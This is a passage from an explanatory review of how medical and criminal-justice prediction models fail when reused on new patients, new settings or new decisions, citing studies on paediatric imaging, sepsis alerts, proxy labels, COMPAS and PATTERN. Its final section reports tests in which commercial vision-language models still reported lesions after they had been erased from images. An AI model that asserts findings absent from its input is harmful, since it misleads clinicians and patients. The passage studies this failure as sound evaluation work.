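Size may not be the whole explanation either. Hardie and colleagues tested two detectors on the same adults and the same children, allowing each detector two false alarms per scan. Sensitivity fell from 83.9% in adults to 68.4% in children for an older design that used features chosen by engineers, and from 95.5% to 53.1% for a deep learning system. The deep learning system lost more sensitivity on the same small nodules, perhaps because it was more affected by nodule size or because it had learned more that was specific to adult lungs. Anyone who had chosen between the two by their adult scores would have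 picked the worse one for children.

Radiation dose is another possible cause, since doctors try to keep children's doses as low as they can, and low-dose scans are noisier. According to Applied Radiology's *CAD May Decrease Sensitivity of Pediatric Low-Dose Lung CT Scans* (2024), two detectors found fewer nodules on low-dose scans than on standard scans of the same patients, especially nodules under 5 mm. Salman and colleagues simulated doses down to a quarter of the original and saw no significant change, but their detector found only about a quarter of the nodules at any dose.

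### Normal anatomy that looks like disease

For some findings, the right answer depends on the patient's age. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged, a condition called cardiomegaly, partly by dividing its width by the width of the chest. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) gives the normal ratio as below 50% in adults but below 60% in newborns. A ratio of 55% therefore indicates an enlarged heart in an adult but is normal in a newborn.

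In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of one network to recognise cardiomegaly, each on a different collection of mostly adult X-rays from Vietnam, Spain or the United States. They then tested all four on X-rays of healthy Vietnamese children aged 0 to 10, so every positive result was a false alarm.

In children, the false alarm rate rose steadily as age fell, with a correlation of −0.928, which measures how regular the trend was, not how steep. Healthy adults showed no consistent trend with age. The pattern in children appeared whichever collection a model had trained on, including the Vietnamese one, so a change of country cannot explain it. Hua and colleagues also adjusted the contrast of the children's images to match the adult ones, but this did not reduce the false alarms. Because all the children were healthy, the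 experiment could not measure missed cases.

X-rays show signs of age, for instance in the bones, so a single rule could in principle label both adults and babies correctly. But an algorithm that learns only from adult X-rays has no examples of the part of that rule that applies to babies. Hua and colleagues found that children made up less than 1% of patients in 116 public medical image collections that recorded age.

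Shin and colleagues saw the same problem when they ran Lunit INSIGHT, a commercial program approved for adult chest X-rays, on 2,273 X-rays of children at a Korean hospital. It classified 87.5% of them correctly, compared with the 97–99% its maker reports for adults. Only 15.3% of the children had anything wrong, so a program that called every X-ray normal would have scored 84.7%. The software found 67.2% of the abnormal X-rays, and fewer than one in eight of its cardiomegaly alarms were correct.

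Excluding cardiomegaly, children aged two or under accounted for a third of the X-rays and 81.5% of the errors. By these figures, the software was wrong about roughly a quarter of the youngest children and 3% of the rest. It gave one baby's normal thymus, a gland in the upper chest that is large in infancy, an abnormality score of 88%. The software may have performed somewhat worse than these figures suggest, because the radiologist who decided the correct answers could see its results.

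#### Moving the threshold

A hospital cannot retrain a commercial product, but it may be able to change the score at which it raises an alarm. Lunit recommends a threshold of 15 out of 100 for adults. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included Lunit staff, tested a later version on 958 children in Freiburg. The AUROC was 0.96 at ages 7 to 14 and 0.91 at ages 2 to 6. The best threshold for the whole group was 44.5, which raised specificity (the share of healthy children correctly cleared) from 82.3% to 92.4% but lowered sensitivity from 87.5% to 80.0%.

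*Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*, a follow-up by Shin's group in Korea, reached nearly the opposite result. Its best thresholds were 15 for nodules, 14 for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), 11 for a collapsed lung and 6 for fluid around the lung. The two teams were optimising different things, since the German threshold covers any finding and the Korean ones cover one finding each. Still, a hospital that copied either setting could not be sure it suited its own patients. Optimising the threshold also helped the youngest children little, raising sensitivity for a collapsed lung in those aged two or under only from 50% to 60%.

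### A model that transferred well

In October 2026, a large test gave a much better result. Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, trained a model on small-intestine biopsies from 8,421 adults. In coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten damages the gut lining, and pathologists look for that damage under a microscope. The researchers tested the model on 708 children, 86 of whom had the disease, from hospitals in Edinburgh and Southampton that had supplied no training data.

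| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Sensitivity | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| Specificity | 98.8% | 98.4% |

This comparison is fairer than most in the review, because the adult figures also come from hospitals that the model had not trained on. For each hospital, the researchers trained the model on the others and tested it on that one.

Jaeckle and colleagues conclude that the tissue changes of coeliac disease, such as the loss of villi (the tiny finger-like projections that line the intestine), are similar enough at all ages for the model to recognise them. The model also examines small patches of tissue, in which body proportions hardly show, whereas on a chest X-ray the size of the heart relative to the chest is part of the evidence. The model did no worse on the youngest children than on the others, finding 90% of cases at ages 1 to 5, although there were only ten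 such cases.

Age may not be the only reason for the good result. The training slides came from five hospitals and five types of scanner, and the researchers standardised the stain colours, which would have helped with any new hospital. They say they could not isolate the effect of age because the hospitals and scanners also changed. Three of them own shares in Lyzeum, a company the lead author is affiliated with.

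The model's AUROC was almost unchanged, so it still ranked children with coeliac disease above those without it. But its sensitivity dropped at the fixed cut-off of 50%, where it missed 17 of the 86 cases, about 20%, compared with 11% in adults. The model made no mistakes among the 467 children for whom it was most confident, but the reported confidence intervals imply that only 12 of them had the disease. The intervals also imply that about a third of the children with coeliac disease fell into the intermediate range, where the model gives no clear answer, compared with 12% of the other children.

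### New settings for adult patients

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of lung cancer prediction models*, tested eight models that estimate whether a lung nodule is cancer. None generalised well across hospitals and clinical settings, and all eight did poorly on nodules that doctors had chosen to biopsy. Doctors tend to biopsy the nodules they are unsure about, so this group probably contains fewer easy cases.

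The best-known check on a deployed system examined a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals, where it continually scored each patient's risk. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

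Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays. About one in eight alarms was correct. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, but they made up only 7% of sepsis cases.

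The gap reflects both the change of hospital and a change in how sepsis was defined. Epic had relied on billing codes, and the Michigan researchers used a different definition. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first, so the 2021 figures describe an older version.

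In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) counted only the predictions that the original model had made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Its performance was then close to guessing. Much of its apparent skill may have come from records of what the doctors were already doing.

### Source accuracy as a guide to target accuracy

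Hospitals would find it easier to choose a model if they could predict such losses. The domain adaptation bound limits how far source and target accuracy can differ, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. In practice the two can be much more closely related than the bound requires. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each one on both its source and a shifted target. For many of the shifts, the results fell close to a straight line:

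Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The constants a and b depend on the pair of distributions. If a were −0.5 and b were 1, models with 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy on the source would have about 78%, 87% and 97% on the target, so all of them would lose accuracy but keep the same ranking.

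Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in the converted target scores. For satellite photographs from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training examples moved it along the line but rarely off it.

Finding the line, though, requires measuring several models on labelled target data, which a hospital with one downloaded model and no labels can't do. The pattern also has exceptions. With photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the line explained 88.1% of the variation for networks already trained on ImageNet and 53.6% for those trained from scratch. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which whether the pattern holds depends on how a shift changes the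 way the inputs vary together, but they present it only as a starting point for a theory.

The exception closest to medical practice is Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue patches from several hospitals. The task is to detect whether a patch contains tumour, so guessing is right half the time. Models that scored 95% on the source hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one. The spread remained wide after Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs.

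#### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on source data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, one tissue classifier might rely on the shape of the cells and another on a shade of stain that happens to occur with tumours in the source hospitals. Both would do equally well on test slides from those hospitals, but only the first would stay accurate at a hospital that stains its slides differently.

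The differences can come from chance alone. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The networks were about equally accurate on photographs from familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A published accuracy figure for one network is therefore weak evidence of how another network trained the same way would do in a new clinic.

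### Predicting accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled target inputs. One of the simplest uses the model's confidence. If the model is right on 90% of source inputs, the method finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of them. If the model's confidence exceeds that threshold on 70% of target inputs, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Another method runs several models on the target inputs and measures how often they agree.

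*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models by accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation and −1 means exactly backwards. The last column of the table shows how many methods had a correlation above 0.7.

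| Dataset | What changed | Confidence method | Agreement method | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, blur and the like | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 of 10 |
| FMoW | Year and region of satellite photographs | 0.964 | 0.859 | 4 of 10 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital supplying the tissue | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 of 10 |
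| CheXpert | Demographic make-up of X-ray patients | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 of 10 |

The methods worked well on artificially damaged images, which earlier researchers had mostly used to test them, but were much less reliable on the two medical datasets. The average correlation across all ten methods was −0.248 for CheXpert, so a hospital using them to choose a model would often have picked a worse one. The averages slightly understate how well the methods perform as a group, because one method ranks models backwards on most of the datasets and would usually do better with its sign reversed. On CheXpert, however, that method was one of the few with a positive score.

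Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods cope better when only the inputs change than when the relation between inputs and labels changes too. Nine of the ten did well on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, which don't change the correct label. They did badly where models had learned a misleading shortcut. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, most blond people in the training data were women, so the models labelled blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence will then predict high accuracy. The same error might occur with the cardiomegaly models if they labelled babies' hearts as enlarged with high confidence.

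A hospital usually needs to know how often its one model will be wrong, and even a perfect ranking would not show that. To measure it, the hospital needs its own labelled cases, including enough with the disease. Jaeckle and colleagues had 708 children, but only 86 had coeliac disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 71% to 87%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many children with the disease, or about 2,800 children in total at the same rate of disease.

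## When the output is used for a different purpose

A hospital that labels its own cases can measure how often a model gets the label wrong. But if it uses the model's predictions to make a decision that depends on something other than the label, the decision can be bad even when the predictions are accurate and the patients are like those in the training data. A filter for unfamiliar inputs can't detect this problem, because the inputs are familiar.

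### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

Suppose a clinic has six patients, three places on a programme for the sickest, and a model that predicts exactly what each patient will cost next year. Patients A, B and C can see doctors easily, and the clinic spends $2,000 a year on each of their chronic conditions. D, E and F live far away and miss appointments, so the clinic spends only $1,200 a year on each condition.

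| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost next year | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $10,000 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | $6,000 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | $2,000 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 6 | $7,200 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 4 | $4,800 | 4 | 3 |
| F | 2 | $2,400 | 5 | 5 |

If the clinic picks the three most expensive patients, it takes A, D and B. The three sickest are D, A and E. The model predicted every patient's cost correctly, but the clinic made the wrong decision about two of its six patients. With a less accurate model that overestimated E's cost at $6,500, the clinic would have chosen the right three.

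To put this generally, let Y be the label the model trained on (here, whether a patient is among the most expensive half), Z the answer the decision needs (whether the patient is among the sickest half), and f the model's answer. Then

P(Y ≠ Z) − P(f ≠ Y) ≤ P(f ≠ Z) ≤ P(Y ≠ Z) + P(f ≠ Y)

The right-hand inequality holds because f can be wrong about Z only if it is wrong about Y or if Y and Z differ. The left-hand one holds because, wherever Y and Z differ, f must disagree with at least one of them. In the example, Y and Z differ for a third of the patients. In a larger clinic with the same proportions, a model that is wrong about Y 2% of the time would be wrong about Z between 31% and 35% of the time. A model that made no errors about Y would still be wrong about Z 33% of the time.

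The developer cannot use training data that contain only Y to work out how often Y and Z differ. Zhao's argument about unfamiliar inputs applies here even though every input is familiar. Two clinics could have identical patients and costs but opposite correct decisions, and no model could be right in both. The PQ and TDS guarantees don't cover this case because they assume that the labelling rule stays the same.

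Real labels are rarely this misleading. People use cost as a proxy for illness because the two usually rise together, but someone has to measure how much they diverge.

### Health costs as a measure of illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The study compared the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 with their medical records and insurance claims.

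The software used a year of claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

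Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicting cost accurately meant underestimating how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on other barriers to care, such as transport, work, distrust of the health system and doctors' bias.

The researchers ran a simulation to show how this affected places on the programme. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have. Real software would have to predict these, so the share it achieved would probably be well below 46.5%.

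A second experiment gives a better idea of what changing the label can achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, each with a different label, and tested them on the rest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
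|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last, but the models differ by less than five percentage points on the first three measures. A developer who looked only at those three might treat the labels as interchangeable.

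Doctors' judgment made little difference to the share of Black patients who joined the programme, which was 19.2%. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. They kept the same sample, inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

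The original label was a reasonable choice in some ways. One aim of these programmes is to save money, and an industry review of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. Nor is illness necessarily the right label. A health system that wants to do the most good needs to know

benefit = expected health with the programme − expected health without it

A very ill patient may gain little from extra appointments. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, but comparing the labels doesn't test that assumption.

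### COMPAS at sentencing

The cost software was meant for care management, but courts have used a risk score called COMPAS for a decision that its makers did not originally design it to inform. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that uses criminal records and an interview to rate a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Its maker, Northpointe (2011), described its use in decisions about offenders' placement, supervision and case management.

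The best-known ruling on the wider use of COMPAS is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the judge gave him high COMPAS scores for all three kinds of risk it covered. It also included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

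The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years of confinement followed by five of supervision. He appealed, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process.

The justices agreed that COMPAS was "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence. A sentence can serve to deter, rehabilitate, punish or keep an offender away from the public, while COMPAS assesses only treatment needs and the risk of reoffending. In an example from Wisconsin's corrections department, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even without ever having committed a violent offence. These traits don't make the crime before the court any worse, and judges often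 treat youth as a reason for leniency.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the sentence unanimously. It reasoned that judges need more complete information than their intuition provides. Northpointe treats its weighting of the factors as a trade secret, so Loomis could not see it, but he could check the answers about his criminal history. Above all, the trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the justices concluded that the scores had little or no influence on it.

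The justices also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Judges may use the scores as one factor, but not the deciding one, in determining whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Reports containing the scores must warn that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing and that nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population. Chief Justice Roggensack added that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

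Judges would probably struggle to follow these limits consistently. When the choice is between probation and prison, deciding whether someone can live safely in the community comes close to deciding whether to imprison them. If Loomis's sentence would have been the same without the scores, his case gives no evidence that they improve sentencing. Justice Abrahamson, who joined the ruling, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about the tool.

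The maker's position on what COMPAS was for also shifted. According to *36. Sentencing*, a set of notes on Wisconsin appeals, the tool's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing. Yet Northpointe's *Connecting the Dots* (2015) promoted "evidence-based sentencing decisions". A company can widen a tool's stated purpose without changing what the tool predicts, and doing so may bring new legal duties.

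### PATTERN during the pandemic

American federal prisons use a different score, PATTERN, which the government created under the First Step Act of 2018. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism*, the law's prison reforms aimed to reduce reoffending by directing programmes and services to prisoners, and PATTERN assesses their risk of committing crimes after release.

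In March 2020, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to move some prisoners to home confinement to protect them from COVID-19. His memo, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), denied priority to anyone whose PATTERN score was above the "minimum" category. Officials also had to consider the prisoner's age, vulnerability to the virus, conduct, offence and plans after release. Each move required a separate medical assessment showing that it was unlikely to raise the prisoner's risk of infection.

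This decision involves weighing the danger to the prisoner of staying in prison against the danger to the public of moving them to home confinement with location monitoring. PATTERN gives no information about the first danger and only indirect information about the second. Its general score counts any return to federal custody or any new arrest, except for most traffic offences, within three years of release as reoffending. A breach of release conditions can therefore count, even if nobody was hurt.

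In its *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (2020), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected that PATTERN was not intended for this use. The coalition, which opposes all such tools for release decisions, noted that someone with an 89% chance of avoiding both arrest and a return to custody could still not get priority. In a government analysis of a sample of prisoners, 30% of White men but only 7% of Black men fell into the minimum-risk category.

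The objection about intended use needs qualifying because, as Law360 points out, the First Step Act itself created routes to early release, so linking PATTERN to release was not entirely new. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Home Confinement* (2023) describes a tool that also gives prisoners opportunities to lower their scores. As The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights observed, prisoners had received their first scores by mid-January 2020, so hardly any could have lowered them by March.

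PATTERN is fairly good at predicting its own label. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for a later version. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, did the first external validation and also found the tool highly predictive. An official in spring 2020 could not have used either result to determine which prisoners would be better off at home.

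It isn't clear how many people the cut-off kept in prison. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the Coleman prison complex in Florida had reviewed 919 prisoners and refused 623. It refused them because of violent or sexual offences, detainers (requests to hold a prisoner for another authority) or scores that did not qualify, but the total isn't broken down by reason. Truthout's *Feds Made It Harder to Free Prisoners Amid COVID* reports that a federal judge told officials at Elkton prison in Ohio to consider people rated low risk as well as minimum risk. The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to halt the order.

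Four years later, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *CARES Act Shows Promise in Reducing Recidivism* (2024) reported encouragingly on the people who had moved home under the pandemic law. The Bureau's *Brief Technical Evaluation Report* (2024) describes the law as covering people with a low or minimum security risk who also had medical risk factors. We can't tell from their success whether the prisoners the Bureau turned down could also have gone home safely.

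### The portability trap

In 2019 Selbst and others called the mistake of moving a system into a social setting it was not designed for the "portability trap". They blamed the engineering habit of valuing code that people can reuse anywhere. *Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI* (Papakyriakopoulos, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) summarises the trap as a result of pursuing solutions that scale.

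That habit serves programmers well in most of their work. A routine that sorts a list is correct whether the list contains surnames or prices, and whatever the user does with it afterwards, but a risk score can be right for one decision and wrong for another. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) similarly states that greater predictive accuracy does not generally ensure good outcomes once people base decisions on the predictions.

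There are still good reasons to reuse a classifier. A small county or hospital may lack the data and staff to build its own model, and an established tool at least has known weaknesses. Kather and colleagues reused their tissue classifier to predict survival, but they tested the new score on separate patients first. The improved care-management software reused almost everything except the label. The CSG Justice Center's *Advancing Fairness and Transparency* (2022) recommends that agencies explain how a risk tool was developed and validated, state its intended use, and write a policy for using it locally.

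A validation study supports a new use only if it measures the outcome that the new decision is about. Earlier studies of COMPAS in New York and California tested how well it predicted reoffending. A similar study in Wisconsin would have answered one of the court's concerns, but not its concern about whether the tool fit the new use. Such a study could help a judge who wants to protect the public. But if the judge is deciding how much punishment someone deserves, no later event can be used to check the score.

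The test must also use the cut-off that will apply in practice and examine the people on each side of it, since similar averages can hide very different selections, as they did with the care-management labels. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, explain that several common measures of fairness between groups cannot all hold at once unless the groups have the same underlying rates or the model is perfect. Whoever runs the test must therefore choose which errors matter most for this decision. Wrongly keeping a vulnerable prisoner in a prison with an outbreak may be worse than assigning them to an unnecessary training course.

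Past decisions can also distort the results. A person kept in prison cannot be arrested for a crime in the community, and a patient who joins a care programme may become healthier because of it. Obermeyer and colleagues had to rule out a large effect of this kind before they could compare scores with later health.

Finally, a validation should show whether people make better decisions with the score than without it. The most direct way is to give the score to randomly chosen judges or doctors, withhold it from others, and compare what happens to the people each group decides about. Comparing the tool with something simpler is also useful. Justice Abrahamson cited a study in which a person's gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If four facts are enough, an agency may save little effort by reusing a commercial tool instead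 of building one for its own decision.

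## Whether broadly trained models remove the problem

The classifiers described so far each have one domain and a fixed list of answers. Many people now give the same images to general-purpose models, which developers train on very broad data and offer for many tasks, with no single stated domain. A vision-language model of this kind takes an image and text. Given a street photograph, it can reply that the picture shows a street, which the colon classifier cannot do.

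This prevents the crudest mistakes. But in tests published in November 2026, leading models of this kind still reported lesions that were no longer in the image, and their diagnoses could change with the order of the options.

### Classification by description

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* how CLIP, the best-known early vision-language model, classifies images. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns text into a list of the same length. Its developers trained both on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying texts. Each training step uses a batch of matching pairs and adjusts the weights so that each image's list, treated as a vector, points in nearly the same direction as its own text's list and away from those of the other texts.

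To classify an image, the user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The model computes the cosine similarity s between the image and each description, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

P(class c) = e^(s_c/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + … + e^(s_C/τ))

Here C is the number of classes and τ is a number set during training. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the new task. CLIP needs only the name of each new class, whereas TAIL needed a few labelled images of it.

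Suppose τ is 0.01 and a street photograph has similarities of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 with descriptions of tumour, stroma and muscle. These are all low, but dividing them by τ gives 12, 10 and 8, and the formula gives tumour a probability of 0.87. So CLIP's softmax has the same weakness as the colon classifier's. With CLIP, the user can add a fourth description, "a photo of a street", without any retraining, but someone has to think of adding it. If its similarity is 0.28, it gets almost all of the probability.

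Broad training also rewards the network for keeping information about the domain. Yang and colleagues argue that a colon classifier can discard whatever all its training images share, because that never helps to choose a label. CLIP has to match an X-ray to its own caption among captions of dogs and streets, so the kind of image is useful evidence. This probably helps explain why features from a broadly trained network worked well as a domain filter.

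Newer systems combine an image network with a large language model and are trained to follow instructions. They answer users' questions in words, so the output can be a class name or a warning that the image is of the wrong kind or too poor to read.

Li and colleagues note, however, that models like CLIP struggle with satellite images and fine-grained classes unless they get further training. A model that matches images to text can also fail on a new collection of the same kind of image. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained such a model on one collection of chest X-rays and reports and tested it on another. One version ranked the right text in its top ten, out of 6,800 candidates, for 0.20% of the images, compared with 0.15% by chance. The test was harsh, since it counted equivalent reports as wrong, and the model also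 did badly on the collection it was trained on.

### General models against medical ones

If broad training reduced accuracy too much, hospitals would have little reason to prefer it. *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares six general models with four medical ones, all freely available models of the time, on seven sets of questions about medical images. The table gives the highest score in each group.

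| Test (2025) | Best general model | Best medical model |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpert | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| OmniMedVQA | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| PMC-VQA | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 66.0% | 76.1% |
| MMMU, medical part | 70.8% | 63.9% |
| SLAKE (mainly radiology) | 78.0% | 80.3% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 70.4% | 68.9% |

The best general model led on two tests, came within about 2.5 points on three and trailed by ten points on the other two. The largest general model was more than twice the size of the largest medical one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of broader training from the effect of size.

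*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) compared 14 pairs of models released up to March 2026. Each pair consisted of a general model and a medical version of it, so the two did not differ in size. A probe, which is a simple linear classifier, was trained to read answers from each model's internal features. The medical version did better in eight pairs and the general one in six, and the difference was under 2.5 points in 11 of the 14.

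The large commercial models have since moved well ahead of the small specialised ones. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) shows a model several microscope images of one lesion and has it choose among ten diagnoses. Four commercial general models, two versions each of Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6, scored between 57.3% and 78.3% on 436 teaching cases. The best specialised pathology model in the main results scored 41.8%. But when asked to decide whether a lesion was dangerous, the four commercial models classed between 10.3% and 33.6% of the cancers and pre-cancers as benign or as not a tumour.

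A general model's performance also depends on what it is asked about an image. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested six models on 20 unseen wound cases. ChatGPT did best, with 72.5% of its answers judged correct, and the general commercial models did better than the specialised ones. The models made more errors in recommending treatment than in recognising what the pictures showed. The scores are rough because the test included only 20 cases.

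### Recognising an image without reading it correctly

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, November 2026) gives the best evidence on whether current models decline to answer when they should. The study tested nine commercial models on colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and other scans. Each question asked whether a finding was present. A model could answer yes or no, refer the case without deciding, or request a better image.

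They first replaced 183 of the images with a plain grey picture. None of the nine models reported a finding, and all nine requested a better image. This is an advantage over a narrow classifier, which would have given the grey picture a label.

They then erased the lesions from 219 images, using software that fills the gap with a plausible background. To check that models weren't just reacting to the editing, they also made a second version of each image, with the lesion intact and an edit of the same shape elsewhere. The table shows four of the nine models, along with MedScope-4B, a small model the researchers trained on images edited this way.

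| Model (November 2026) | Lesion images answered correctly | Erased lesions still reported | Findings reported on unedited images without a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% |

The nine commercial models still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions, although each had the option of referring the case. Their accuracy on images with a lesion varied by less than six points, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely have separated them. Gurram and colleagues also tested three of the models on 150 of the cases with a cautionary prompt, worked examples or the highest reasoning setting. In every condition, the models still reported more than a third of the erased lesions.

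Erasing a finding can leave traces, which weakens the result somewhat. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist checked 36 of the erased images and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). The surrounding tissue, an instrument in view or some remnant of the lesion could have prompted these answers.

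The models look better on the unedited images, which are closer to ordinary use. Some of the models' findings on these images may have been right, since the radiologist also reported a finding on 5 of the 29.

MedScope-4B's narrow training helped mainly on images like those it covered. The model rarely reported lesions that had been erased from images, but on new collections outside its training data it answered only 47.6% of the lesion images correctly. Gemini 4 Argon, which was trained broadly, answered 74.1% correctly and lost much less accuracy on the new collections. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each with one frame showing a polyp and one without, MedScope-4B told the two apart no better than the model it was built from.

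#### Damaged images

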